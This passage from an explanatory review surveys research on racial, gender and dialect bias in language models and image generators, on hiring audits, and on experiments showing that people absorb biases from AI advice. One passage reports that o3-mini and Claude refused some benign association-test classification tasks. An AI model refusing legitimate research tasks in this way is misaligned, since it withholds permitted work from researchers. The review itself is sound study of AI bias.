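Those models are old, but a small replication suggests that some later ones have the same problem. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) gave three models 15 pairs of sentences and asked them to choose three adjectives for each writer from a short list. The table shows how often the models chose each of two adjectives for the 15 sentences in each variety.

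| Model | "Intelligent", mainstream English | "Intelligent", African American English | "Lazy", mainstream English | "Lazy", African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 | 14 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 15 | 14 | 3 | 8 |

When Claude Haiku had to choose whether a sentence's writer was a software engineer or a janitor, it chose janitor for 14 of the 15 sentences in African American English and 8 of the 15 in mainstream English. The other two models showed little or no difference between the dialects on that question.

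Fifteen pairs are too few to measure the effect's size, and some pairs differ in more than dialect. In one, "I prefer to talk it out instead of fighting" becomes "I'd rather talk than throw hands", which adds slang as well as changing the grammar. The forced choices are also artificial, because a user would rarely ask a chatbot whether a stranger is lazy. But a chatbot that screens job applications or marks essays has to judge people partly by their writing, and it could do so without anyone mentioning race.

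### Testing associations

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test, to look for hidden bias more systematically. In the human version, people sort words and faces by pressing keys. Many are slower when "Black" shares a key with "pleasant" than when "white" does, even if they sincerely support equality.

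A chatbot presses no keys, so the researchers gave it a list of words and two names, such as Julia and Ben, and told it to write one of the names after each word. Half of the words concerned, say, home and half work. The score is

(share of Julia's words that concern home) + (share of Ben's words that concern work) − 1.

The bias score is 1 if every choice fits the stereotype, 0 if the choices are balanced and −1 if every choice goes against the stereotype. In one test of school subjects, GPT-4 assigned five arts subjects and two sciences to "girl", and two arts subjects and five sciences to "boy". Adding the stereotypical share for each word and subtracting 1 gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another test, GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

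One study tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of them, and larger models tended to show more bias. The bias on sexual orientation went against the usual direction and favoured gay people.

The researchers then tested whether the chatbots' decisions were biased. In one test, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. It was also more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretarial job and a white candidate for an executive one. These biases were weaker than those in the word test, but they also appeared for 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

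When GPT-4's association score was one point higher, the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group were about 2.7 times as high. This link is less convincing because GPT-4 did both tasks in the same conversation. Writing "Julia" beside "wedding" may have made it more likely to give her the wedding workshop. The decisions also resembled the word test by design. Stronger evidence would come from separate conversations and from decisions in which the candidates' qualifications mattered.

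In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) found bias in all ten models they tested, strongest for race and for social and economic status. Models with stronger biased associations were more likely to make discriminatory choices in medical scenarios.

Bai and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was less biased when it was asked about one person at a time. It nearly always agreed that a female student should study science, but when it had to assign science and the humanities to a woman and a man, it tended to give science to the man. A weak association can decide the result when the model has to favour one of two people, but not when it can simply agree to a suggestion about one person.

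Newer models often write out intermediate steps, called reasoning, before they answer, and this can change the score. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave the word test to four model families, with and without reasoning, using 15 stereotypes.

| Model family | Bias score without reasoning | Bias score with reasoning |
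|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

If a model divides the words equally between the two names, a score of 0.59 means that about 79 per cent of its choices fit the stereotype, and a score of 0.18 means that about 59 per cent do. Claude's result is the more convincing of the two large drops because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For GPT, they had to compare two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in other ways.

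Reasoning did not similarly reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative tone of the word "cause", which often appears near words like "damage". Perhaps reasoning helps some models, though evidently not all, to detect a sensitive subject and apply what post-training taught them about it. When Apsel and Jones asked Llama, which has no built-in reasoning, to think step by step, its score did not change. Jia and colleagues likewise found that step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce bias.

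### Do longer answers mean prejudice?

In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) replaced the reaction times from the human test with the length of a model's reasoning, counted in tokens (words and pieces of words).

The researchers gave each model a rule for classifying names, then asked it to classify one, such as Steve. In one condition the rule matched the stereotype, with men's names going under "career" and women's under "family". In the other the rule was reversed. They repeated this with ten tests and 20 wordings, making 12,920 requests to each of the commercial models.

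Four of the five models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) generally used more tokens when the rule went against the stereotype. The average increase for o3-mini was 53 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite in the tests on race and gender. It used about 67 more tokens to put men with careers and women with families than to do the reverse.

The extra tokens probably don't measure prejudice. All five models, including Claude, also wrote more when they had to classify flowers as unpleasant and insects as pleasant, a task that involves no social group. An instruction that contradicts common usage may take more steps to follow. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models tend to form an early guess and reflect at length when later steps conflict with it, which could explain the extra tokens.

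The token counts are reasonable evidence that the models associate men with careers, but not that they treat anyone worse. A model that follows an instruction correctly gives the same answer whether it uses 100 tokens or 200.

Claude's reversal is also hard to interpret. Lee and Lai think safety training is the likely cause, and Claude discussed bias in its reasoning far more often than the other models whose reasoning they could read. It mentioned the Implicit Association Test by its initials 1,672 times. But 1,231 of those mentions came when the rule went against the stereotype, which is when Claude wrote less, so recognising the test cannot by itself explain why it wrote more when the rule matched the stereotype.

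The refusals are more informative because they change what the user gets. Almost all of them came in the tests on race. OpenAI and Anthropic had apparently both trained their models to avoid offensive associations, but the models tended to refuse in opposite cases. When o3-mini refused, the rule went against the stereotype 85 per cent of the time, for example by pairing Black people's names with pleasant words and white people's with unpleasant ones. When Claude refused, the rule fitted the stereotype 84 per cent of the time.

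### Why hiring audits disagree

Hiring is the most studied use, and the results conflict. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) describes how Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan audited three models from Mistral AI, Salesforce and Contextual AI. They put 120 first names on more than 550 real résumés and had the models rank the résumés for over 500 real job listings. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of tests and names associated with Black people in 9 per cent. They favoured men's names in 52 per cent and women's in 11 per cent.

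These figures are shares of statistical tests, though news reports often treat them as applicants' chances. Dunham counts 27 gender tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations, and 37 per cent of them found no difference. So about 14 tests showed a preference for men, three for women and ten for neither. The figures show how consistent the bias was but not how strong, because a slight preference counts the same as an overwhelming one.

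In comparisons that combined race and gender, the models never favoured Black men's names over white men's. They favoured Black women's names over Black men's in 67 per cent of tests and the reverse in 15 per cent. An audit that compared only women with men would not have shown how badly Black men did.

Audits of chatbots in 2025 often found the opposite result for gender. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had several leading models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Women scored higher than equally qualified men, while Black men scored lower than otherwise similar candidates. They estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

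*Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs for jobs in 70 professions, and swapped the names to cancel out differences between the CVs. Every model chose women more often overall. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with gaps of up to 12 per cent in interview rates.

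The type of model probably explains part of the conflict. The University of Washington audit used models built for searching documents. These models turn a résumé and a job listing into lists of numbers and rank the résumé by how close the two lists are, so a name's associations in text can affect the ranking. The later audits used models post-trained to act as assistants, which includes training to avoid discrimination. That training could overcorrect and push the models towards favouring women, much as Fulgu and Capraro suspected when they tested GPT-4. This remains a plausible guess because none of these audits compared the same model with and without post-training.

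There is better evidence that the prompt matters. Karvonen and Marks found the large gaps after adding realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best applicants. With simpler prompts, the same models could appear fair. Employers' real instructions are more like the detailed prompts, so a fair result with a simple prompt is only weak evidence that a model would be fair in real hiring.

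Bias also depends on the task. In Rozado's audit, models clearly preferred women when comparing two CVs, but the preference was negligible when they scored each CV alone. Bai and colleagues also found stronger bias when models compared people than when they judged them one at a time, though in their study the comparisons favoured men for science and management. Comparison seems to magnify bias in either direction. The direction may depend on how obviously the question concerns discrimination. Choosing between a man and a woman for a job is a familiar test of fairness, so it is more likely to trigger what the model has learned about fairness than matching two people to two workshops or suggesting what a woman should negotiate.

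This would also explain how a model could prefer a woman's CV and then advise her to ask for less money, although nobody has yet tested both tasks in one audit. Other details, such as the applicant's age, can also reverse a result. When ChatGPT scored the résumés it had written for Guilbeault and colleagues, it favoured women among young applicants but men among older ones. AI hiring tools therefore don't consistently favour men or women, and an employer would have to test its own model with its own instructions and the kind of applicants it gets. The evidence on Black men is more consistent. They did worst in both the University of Washington audit and the one by An and colleagues, though Karvonen and Marks's results show that they don't always.

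### How often real users get such answers

Audits test models on requests that researchers send, which may differ from those that most people send. All 80,000 requests in the main test by Born and colleagues concerned one kind of decision and included a name and pronouns. The answer to an everyday question, such as how to boil an egg, may not depend on who asks. Researchers need a representative sample of real conversations to measure how often a user's identity changes an answer in ordinary use, and chatbot companies hold most of those conversations.

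OpenAI's own study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), examined whether ChatGPT's answers changed with the user's name, which it may retain from an earlier conversation. The researchers took real requests, generated answers for users with different names and had another model compare the answers, so that nobody had to read private chats. That model's judgements matched those of human judges more than 90 per cent of the time for gender, but less often for race.

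The quality of the answers did not differ overall between names associated with different genders, races or ethnic groups. When a name changed an answer, the change reflected a harmful stereotype less than 1 per cent of the time. The rate was highest for GPT-3.5, the oldest model, and for open-ended tasks such as writing a story. In one example, a request for simple projects for "ECE" produced an answer about early childhood education for a user named Jessica and about electrical and computer engineering for a user named William.

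These results suggest that blatant stereotyping by name was rare in ordinary use, but they do not rule out the kind of bias that Born and colleagues found. If ChatGPT tells William to ask for $152,000 and Jessica to ask for $150,000, each answer looks reasonable, and a judge who compares them may see no stereotype. The pattern appears only in the average of many answers. A study of names would also miss any bias based on dialect or writing style, which can affect users who never give a name.

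Even if a harmful stereotype appeared in only one of every 10,000 answers, a service that gave a billion answers a day would produce 100,000 such answers daily. OpenAI's figures are for its 2024 models, and outside researchers cannot repeat the study on current models without similar access to users' conversations. An audit of answers alone also cannot show what people do with them, such as whether a recruiter follows a biased recommendation.

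## An experiment that passed a bias from people to AI and back to people

Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a bias from one group of people to an AI trained on their answers, and from that AI to the judgements of other people. Their paper, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* and reports experiments with 1,401 participants in all.

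In the main experiment, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. The task had nothing to do with race or gender, but it had a right answer, so the researchers could measure a bias exactly.

### From people to a neural network

The researchers used 50 versions of a face, blended in small steps from entirely sad to entirely happy. Each of 50 participants saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and answered "more sad" or "more happy" for each set. Half of the sets were sadder than the midpoint of the scale and half were happier, so an unbiased person would answer "more sad" about 50 per cent of the time. The participants did so 53 per cent of the time, with 57 per cent in the first block of trials and 52 per cent in the later blocks.

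Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network, of a type common in image recognition, on the participants' 5,000 answers. They tested it on 300 new sets, again half sad and half happy, and it classified 65 per cent of them as "more sad". This was a bias of 15 percentage points, compared with 3 points in the participants.

The same network was 96 per cent accurate when the researchers trained it on the correct answers, so its design was not the problem. They suspected the problem was inconsistency in people's answers, and tested this with two more sets of training labels. One set was correct except for a 3 per cent change in favour of "more sad". The other was random, except that 53 per cent of the labels were "more sad".

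| Training labels | Correct labels | Bias in labels | Bias in network | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point | 96% |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points | 94% |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points | 66% |
| Random answers | 50% | 3 points | 50 points | 50% |

The last three sets of labels were equally biased, but the network's bias ranged from 3 to 50 points. Random labels are unrelated to the faces, so the network could do no better than answer "more sad" every time, which matched 53 per cent of its labels. When the labels were nearly all correct, the network could predict them from the faces, and the small majority for "more sad" had little effect.

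People's answers fall between these extremes. In an invented example, 35 of 100 sets are clearly sad, 35 are clearly happy and 30 are close calls. People answer "more sad" for 70 per cent of the sad sets, 36 per cent of the happy sets and 53 per cent of the close calls, for a total of 53 times. A network that always gives the most likely answer, like the program that makes every engineer "he", would answer "more sad" for all the sad sets and all the close calls, for a total of 65 times.

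The real network was slightly more accurate than the people whose answers it was trained on, but five times as biased. Judgements about people, such as who seems competent, are also inconsistent, so a model trained on them could exaggerate a slight prejudice in the same way. The effect would probably be weaker in a chatbot that samples its words.

### From the network to new people

Another 50 people first judged 150 sets of faces on their own and answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. They then judged 300 more sets in six blocks. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer for two seconds and decided whether to change theirs. They changed their answer 33 per cent of the time when the network disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed.

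The main result is that, on average, participants chose "more sad" in 56.3 per cent of their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that set. The share rose from 50.7 per cent in the first block to 61.4 per cent in the last, about three quarters of the way from the participants' starting point to the network's 65 per cent.

The participants had learned a tendency from the network's earlier answers. They could not have been copying its current answer, because they did not yet know it. The faces may have started to look sadder to them, or they may have learned to answer "more sad" when they were unsure.

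Glickman and Sharot describe this as amplification, and the bias did grow as it passed from the first group to the second. But the second group's slight early bias had disappeared with practice, and their answers were balanced overall before they saw any from the network. Seeing the network's answers brought the bias back.

The participants had reason to follow the network's answers. They weren't shown the correct ones, and the network was slightly more accurate than the first group of people had been. Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from a source that seems superior can be rational even when the source is biased.

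### Why people learned more from the network

The researchers repeated the experiment with people in place of the network. A group of 50 studied 100 sets of faces alongside answers from the first group, then each judged ten new sets. They answered "more sad" 55 per cent of the time, not significantly more often than the first group did. When another 50 people saw this group's answers, their own initial answers hardly changed.

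Two things could explain the difference. The network's answers were more biased than people's, and participants may trust an AI more than a stranger. To separate these explanations, Glickman and Sharot recruited two more groups of 50 and misled them about where the answers came from. The table compares all four groups, and its third column shows how much the share of "more sad" first answers rose above each group's starting point.

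| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Rise in "more sad" | Answers changed after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| Network | Another person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Another person | 0.9 points | 11% |

The label strongly affected whether people changed their answers. When told that an AI disagreed with them, people changed their answer about a third of the time, even if the disagreeing answer really came from other people. But the network's answers also made people more biased when they thought the answers came from a person. Hiding that advice comes from an AI would therefore reduce its influence but not eliminate it.

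Participants in the human chain saw only single answers from strangers. Colleagues and friends can also argue, repeat themselves and put pressure on each other, so the experiment does not rule out that people amplify one another's biases in everyday life.

### Biased and accurate advice about moving dots

In a second experiment, 120 people watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage were moving from left to right. They worked with three simple programs, which the researchers presented as AI. One always gave the correct percentage. Another overestimated it by 25 points on average. The third made errors of about the same size, but in both directions.

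Participants again gave their own estimate first. They had to decide how much weight to give the program's answer before they saw it, so they could base that decision only on their experience of earlier rounds.

With the biased program, people's average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The program with errors in both directions caused no significant bias, so people were responding to the errors' consistent direction, not just their size. With the accurate program, people's average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

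Both effects were larger when each new group of 50 people worked with only one program for five blocks. The biased program produced a bias of about 5 points, and the accurate one reduced the average error by 3.6 points. People still picked up only about a fifth of the biased program's overestimate, a much smaller share than they picked up of the network's bias in the face task.

The improvement means that the same kind of learning can also make people more accurate. *Beyond Isolation* (2025) describes a similar result from von Felten and colleagues, in which unbiased advice from an AI screening tool helped users tell which diseases were more common.

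At the end, participants rated the accurate program as having influenced them more than the biased one. They did not rate the biased program as significantly more influential than the one that erred in both directions, although only the biased program had pushed their estimates one way.

Glickman and Sharot conclude that the accurate and biased programs actually influenced people equally. That is hard to establish, because the accurate program changed the size of people's errors and the biased one changed their direction. The changes were similar, at 1.6 and 2.0 percentage points, but finding no significant difference between two effects does not prove that they are equal. There is stronger evidence that people overlooked the biased program's influence.

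Glickman and Sharot suggest that making people aware of the risk might protect them, but they did not test this. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested it in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, using a simulated medical task in which participants classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warnings about AI errors reduced the bias that participants acquired, but warned participants who used the AI still made more mistakes than people who worked alone.

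### Pictures of financial managers

The third experiment tested race and gender directly, using a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of a financial manager and had 30 people classify the 100 faces they used. White men made up 85 per cent of the faces, white women 11 per cent, and everyone else 4 per cent. According to the US labour statistics the researchers cite, only 44 per cent of financial managers are men of any race.

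The researchers then showed 100 participants sets of six photographs and asked who in each set was most likely to be a financial manager. Each set showed a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, all similar in age and attractiveness. After everyone had made 100 choices, half of the participants looked at the generated images for a total of two and a half minutes, seeing three at a time for 1.5 seconds. The other half looked at abstract patterns. Everyone then made another 100 choices.

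| Person chosen | Before generated images | After generated images | Before patterns | After patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 17.1% |

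At the start, participants chose white men about twice as often as they would have at random. After seeing the AI-generated images, they chose white men 5.8 percentage points more often, and more than half of that increase came from choosing Asian women less often. In the control group, the share of white men chosen fell by 1.1 percentage points.

The difference between the two changes is 7 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 13), which is good evidence of an effect but only a rough estimate of its size. Glickman and Sharot found the effect again in a follow-up with a slightly different task.

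Some participants may have guessed the purpose of the study, because they saw AI images of financial managers and then had to say who looked like one. Others may have treated the images as information about the profession. The control group saw no images of people, so the experiment cannot show whether AI images influence people more than ordinary photographs with the same mix of faces would.

Ordinary photographs can affect people's assumptions about gender. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) showed 130 Americans pictures of people in four obscure professions, such as peruker (a wigmaker). Beforehand, most participants guessed that a member of each profession would be a man. Afterwards, they picked a woman 31 per cent of the time for professions where 90 per cent of the pictures showed men, and 58 per cent of the time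 for those with equal numbers of men and women. The balanced pictures also made them more likely to choose a woman when they then had to hire one of two applicants.

Vlasceanu and Amodio took these proportions from Google image searches for the word "person" in different countries. The results contained more men in countries with greater gender inequality, which suggests that a society's inequality affects its search results. But this part of the study was correlational, so some other difference between the countries could explain the pattern.

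Glickman and Sharot used Stable Diffusion 2.1, now an old version, but newer ones have not solved the problem. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 2,000 images with each of four versions, covering 20 occupations. The share classified as male was 77 per cent for version 2.1, 81 per cent for its successor SDXL and 70 per cent for the later SD 3 Medium. The share classified as white rose from 57 per cent in version 2.1 to 62 per cent in SD 3 Medium. The newer versions may therefore still give people a skewed picture of many professions.

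### Would a chatbot have the same effect?

Glickman and Sharot did not test any chatbots. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence for text. Across four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and chose words that fitted their first impressions. The researchers measured how stereotyped these choices were by using earlier participants' ratings of how strongly each word was associated with men or women.

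Participants first chose words for 24 faces without help, and their choices already fitted gender stereotypes. They then chose words for 24 new faces with recommendations they believed came from an AI. Participants whose recommendations always fitted the stereotype made more stereotyped choices than before, while those whose recommendations always contradicted it reversed their original bias.

In the second experiment, people took on 46 per cent of the bias in the stereotyped recommendations but only 29 per cent of the bias in those that reversed the stereotypes. They resisted mainly when the advice gave men traits associated with women. They accepted advice that gave women traits associated with men as readily as stereotyped advice about women.

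In the first two experiments, the researchers chose the recommended words. In the other two, GPT-3.5 wrote short character descriptions around words the researchers supplied, and the bias grew or reversed in much the same way. This shows that text from a language model can pass a stereotype to its readers, but not how often a chatbot would write such text without being given the words.

Participants could also see the advice while they chose, so they may have followed it without learning from it. Glickman and Sharot's face and dots tasks are better evidence of learning, because people answered before they saw the advice. Allan and colleagues used only faces of young white adults, so their results provide no evidence about race.

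Text may also have less effect than pictures. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, people who searched for images of occupations reported slightly stronger gender associations afterwards than people who searched for text about them. Those who used text did not differ significantly from a control group. However, a chatbot, unlike a search result, can tailor its text to the user and answer objections.

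### Replication and the missing second round

No independent team appears to have repeated Glickman and Sharot's experiments exactly, although work by Allan and colleagues and by Vicente and Matute supports some of their findings. Replication matters in this field. In *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) complains that studies are often too small, rarely preregistered and seldom accompanied by public data. He does not mention Glickman and Sharot. They have published their data, but most of their groups had only 50 people.

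They also did not measure whether the effects lasted beyond the experiment. The bias in the face task grew over 300 trials as people repeatedly saw answers from one source, while most people use AI for varied tasks and hear other opinions in between.

The researchers never trained a second network on the answers of people who had learned from the first, which is the largest gap in the experiment. They showed that a bias can pass from people to an AI and on to other people, but not that it grows with each round. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) asserts that biased decisions feed into the next model's training data and that biases "compound across generations". A second network might well have been more biased than the first, since 61 per cent of people's first answers were "more sad" by the end, compared with 53 per cent of the original training labels.

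But the new training data could also include answers from people who had never seen the network's answers, and people who did the face task alone lost most of their bias with practice. Other experiments suggest that people can have a moderating influence on a group that includes AI. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a study by Shiiku and colleagues in which groups revised stories. The stories became less varied in groups made up only of AI, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and variety better. The paper also cites preliminary evidence from Gaubert and colleagues that opinions ended up less polarised in mixed groups.

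## How biased AI advice changes decisions and attitudes

A recruiter who uses a biased screening tool may follow its advice about applicants. After some months, the recruiter may keep favouring the same kind of applicant even without the tool. The recruiter may also come to think less of a whole group, at work and elsewhere. Researchers have tested each effect separately. Evidence for one is weak evidence for another, because people can follow biased advice without changing their opinion of any group.

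### Following a biased recommendation

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people follow racially biased hiring advice. Its 528 American participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. The 16 occupations included well-paid ones, such as sales engineer, and low-paid ones, such as housekeeper.

Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. ChatGPT wrote their work histories, and the researchers had 40 other people rate them, then picked four of similar quality for each job. They then added names and memberships of student and ethnic associations to indicate race. The fifth candidate was unqualified, so choosing him showed that a participant was not paying attention. With only four qualified candidates, an attentive participant had to choose two from one group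 and one from the other.

Participants first chose without advice. In three later rounds, they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. Neutral advice recommended one white and one non-white candidate. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased advice favoured white candidates about three quarters of the time, a rate the researchers took from the three models in the University of Washington audit. They also tested advice that favoured non-white candidates at the same rate.

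The table shows how often white candidates were the majority of those recommended and of those people chose.

| Advice | Well-paid jobs, advice | Well-paid jobs, people | Badly paid jobs, advice | Badly paid jobs, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate, for the others | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
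| Severe, for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe, for the others | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

With no advice or neutral advice, people showed no significant preference for either group. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices did not differ significantly from it. They followed severely biased advice about 90 per cent of the time for well-paid jobs and 85 per cent for badly paid ones, whichever group it favoured.

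The 90 per cent figure is the share of choices in which the recommended group had a majority. The effect on a single applicant is smaller, though still large for advice that contained no information about who was better. Anyone who accepted both recommended candidates gave their group a majority, because only one place remained for the other group. If white candidates are the majority in a share *p* of the choices, each white candidate's chance of an interview is (1 + *p*)/2 and each other candidate's is (2 − *p*)/2. For well-paid jobs, severe advice in favour of white candidates raised a white man's chance from about 75 to 95 per cent and lowered the chance of a man from the other group from about 75 to 55 per cent.

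Participants also had little reason to resist the AI's advice, since the four qualified candidates were about equally good and following it was an easy way to break a tie. The experiment does not show that people would reject a clearly better candidate on an AI's advice. But employers face many close calls in which a biased tool could decide the outcome.

People's opinions of the advice did not reliably predict how much it influenced them. Among participants who later called the recommendations poor, advice severely biased against white candidates still lowered the chance that they would select a white majority for well-paid jobs by about 45 percentage points. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points when severely biased advice matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues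 suggest that these people recognised the stereotype and discounted it. This analysis was exploratory, and participants rated the advice only after using it.

### What a simulated adviser can and cannot show

The researchers simulated the AI's advice, deciding in advance which candidates it would recommend. This let them keep qualifications equal, set the size of the bias and reverse its direction, control they would not have had over a commercial product. When the bias was reversed, people followed advice against white men just as readily as they had followed advice against Black, Asian and Hispanic men, so the advice itself must have influenced their decisions. If they had followed only the advice against Black, Asian and Hispanic men, their own prejudice might have explained the result.

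The experiment was less realistic as a result. A chatbot can explain its ranking and answer questions about it, which might make a bias more convincing or easier to spot. The participants were online volunteers who would never meet the candidates or face a discrimination lawsuit. Recruiters might check the advice more carefully, or less carefully if they have hundreds of applications to read. Participants' previous hiring experience did not help predict who followed the advice.

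Expertise may offer little protection against biased advice in other fields too. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) cites a study by Adam and colleagues in which biased recommendations strongly influenced how both experts and non-experts responded to mental health emergencies.

The severe condition was also more extreme than anything the audits found in chatbots. In the audit by Karvonen and Marks, the gaps in interview rates reached 12 per cent at most. Recruiters who copied such advice exactly would pass on gaps of about that size. Wilson and colleagues' experiment suggests that human reviewers may do little to reduce a tool's bias, whatever its size. That matters because most employers rely on them. In a 2024 survey that the researchers cite, only 21 per cent of companies rejected applicants without human review.

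### Repeating the bias without the AI

Employers sometimes drop a tool after discovering that it is biased, but whether this solves the problem depends on what its users learned from it. Vicente and Matute tested this with a simulated medical task similar to the one they later used to study warnings.

Participants decided whether tissue samples showed an invented disease called Lindsay Syndrome. Each sample was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half learned that a sample with more dark cells than light ones had the disease, and the other half learned the opposite rule. All participants had to apply their rule correctly in a practice round before continuing.

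Some participants then received recommendations from a simulated AI, which classified 50 of 60 samples correctly. It misclassified the other ten, all of which had 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light ones. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who had the AI's help misclassified an average of 2.2 of these ten samples, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone. Almost nobody made mistakes on the other samples, so the AI had clearly caused the extra errors.

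The next two experiments, with about 200 people each, added a phase in which some participants lost the AI's help. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI always got wrong.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, with AI and then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2, alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3, with AI and then alone | 37% | 33% |
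| Experiment 3, alone and then with AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its errors when they later worked without it. In Experiment 2 their error rate halved but was still more than three times that of people who had always worked alone, and in Experiment 3 it hardly fell. The last row shows that even after doing the task well by themselves for 40 samples, participants made as many errors as any other group once the AI began to advise them.

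The bias also spread to samples on which the AI had never given advice. These samples, included in both experiments, had equal numbers of dark and light cells and so had no correct answer. In Experiment 3, people who had started with the AI put 74 per cent of them in the category its errors favoured, compared with 53 per cent for those who had started alone. In Experiment 2, the figures were 58 and 43 per cent.

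Vicente and Matute considered whether people had stopped looking carefully while the AI helped them and needed time to start again, or had learned a new rule from its answers. The results for the ambiguous samples favour the second explanation. If an AI repeatedly says that a sample with 40 per cent dark cells shows the disease, a user could conclude that the threshold is lower than the instructions said, and so judge that a sample with 50 per cent shows it too. Someone who was merely inattentive would have no reason to favour that answer.

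Many participants knew that the AI made mistakes. In Experiment 2, 58 per cent of those the AI had helped said they had detected errors, as did 81 per cent of participants in Experiment 3. Some may have noticed individual errors without seeing that they formed a pattern, which is harder to correct for.

The bias in these experiments was not social. Nobody has a prior opinion about pink cells, and no law or custom requires people to treat them equally. A recruiter who sees a tool repeatedly reject Black applicants may recognise discrimination and resist it. But participants had a clear rule that showed when the AI was wrong. A recruiter judging "potential" has no such rule, so a social bias might be easier to absorb. The best evidence on whether people absorb social bias comes from Glickman and Sharot's experiment on financial managers, in which people chose white men more often after the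 AI-generated pictures were no longer shown.

Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but the phase without AI advice came later in the same session and had only 25 or 40 samples. Their results show that a bias can outlast the advice for a short time, but not that a recruiter would still have it a month later.

### Changing attitudes towards a group

A recruiter could start repeating an AI tool's biases in one job without changing their general beliefs about women or Black people. Evidence that biased AI advice changes those general beliefs is mixed.

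Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, tested whether biased AI images affect people's implicit gender bias in three experiments with 1,881 people. Participants asked a simulated image generator for pictures of people in occupations such as physicist. The researchers controlled how many of the pictures showed women and how many showed men. Afterwards, an Implicit Association Test measured how strongly each participant associated brilliance with men rather than women.

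People who had seen only pictures of objects, such as DVDs, already made this association fairly strongly. Stereotyped pictures of occupations did not make it stronger. Pictures that reversed the stereotype weakened the association in both experiments that tested this.

One possible reason for the asymmetry is that people have already seen so many male physicists that a few more have no effect, while a page of female physicists surprises them. If that is right, stereotyped pictures could still do harm by keeping the association at its present level. The experiments cannot confirm this, because all the participants had been seeing other pictures their whole lives.

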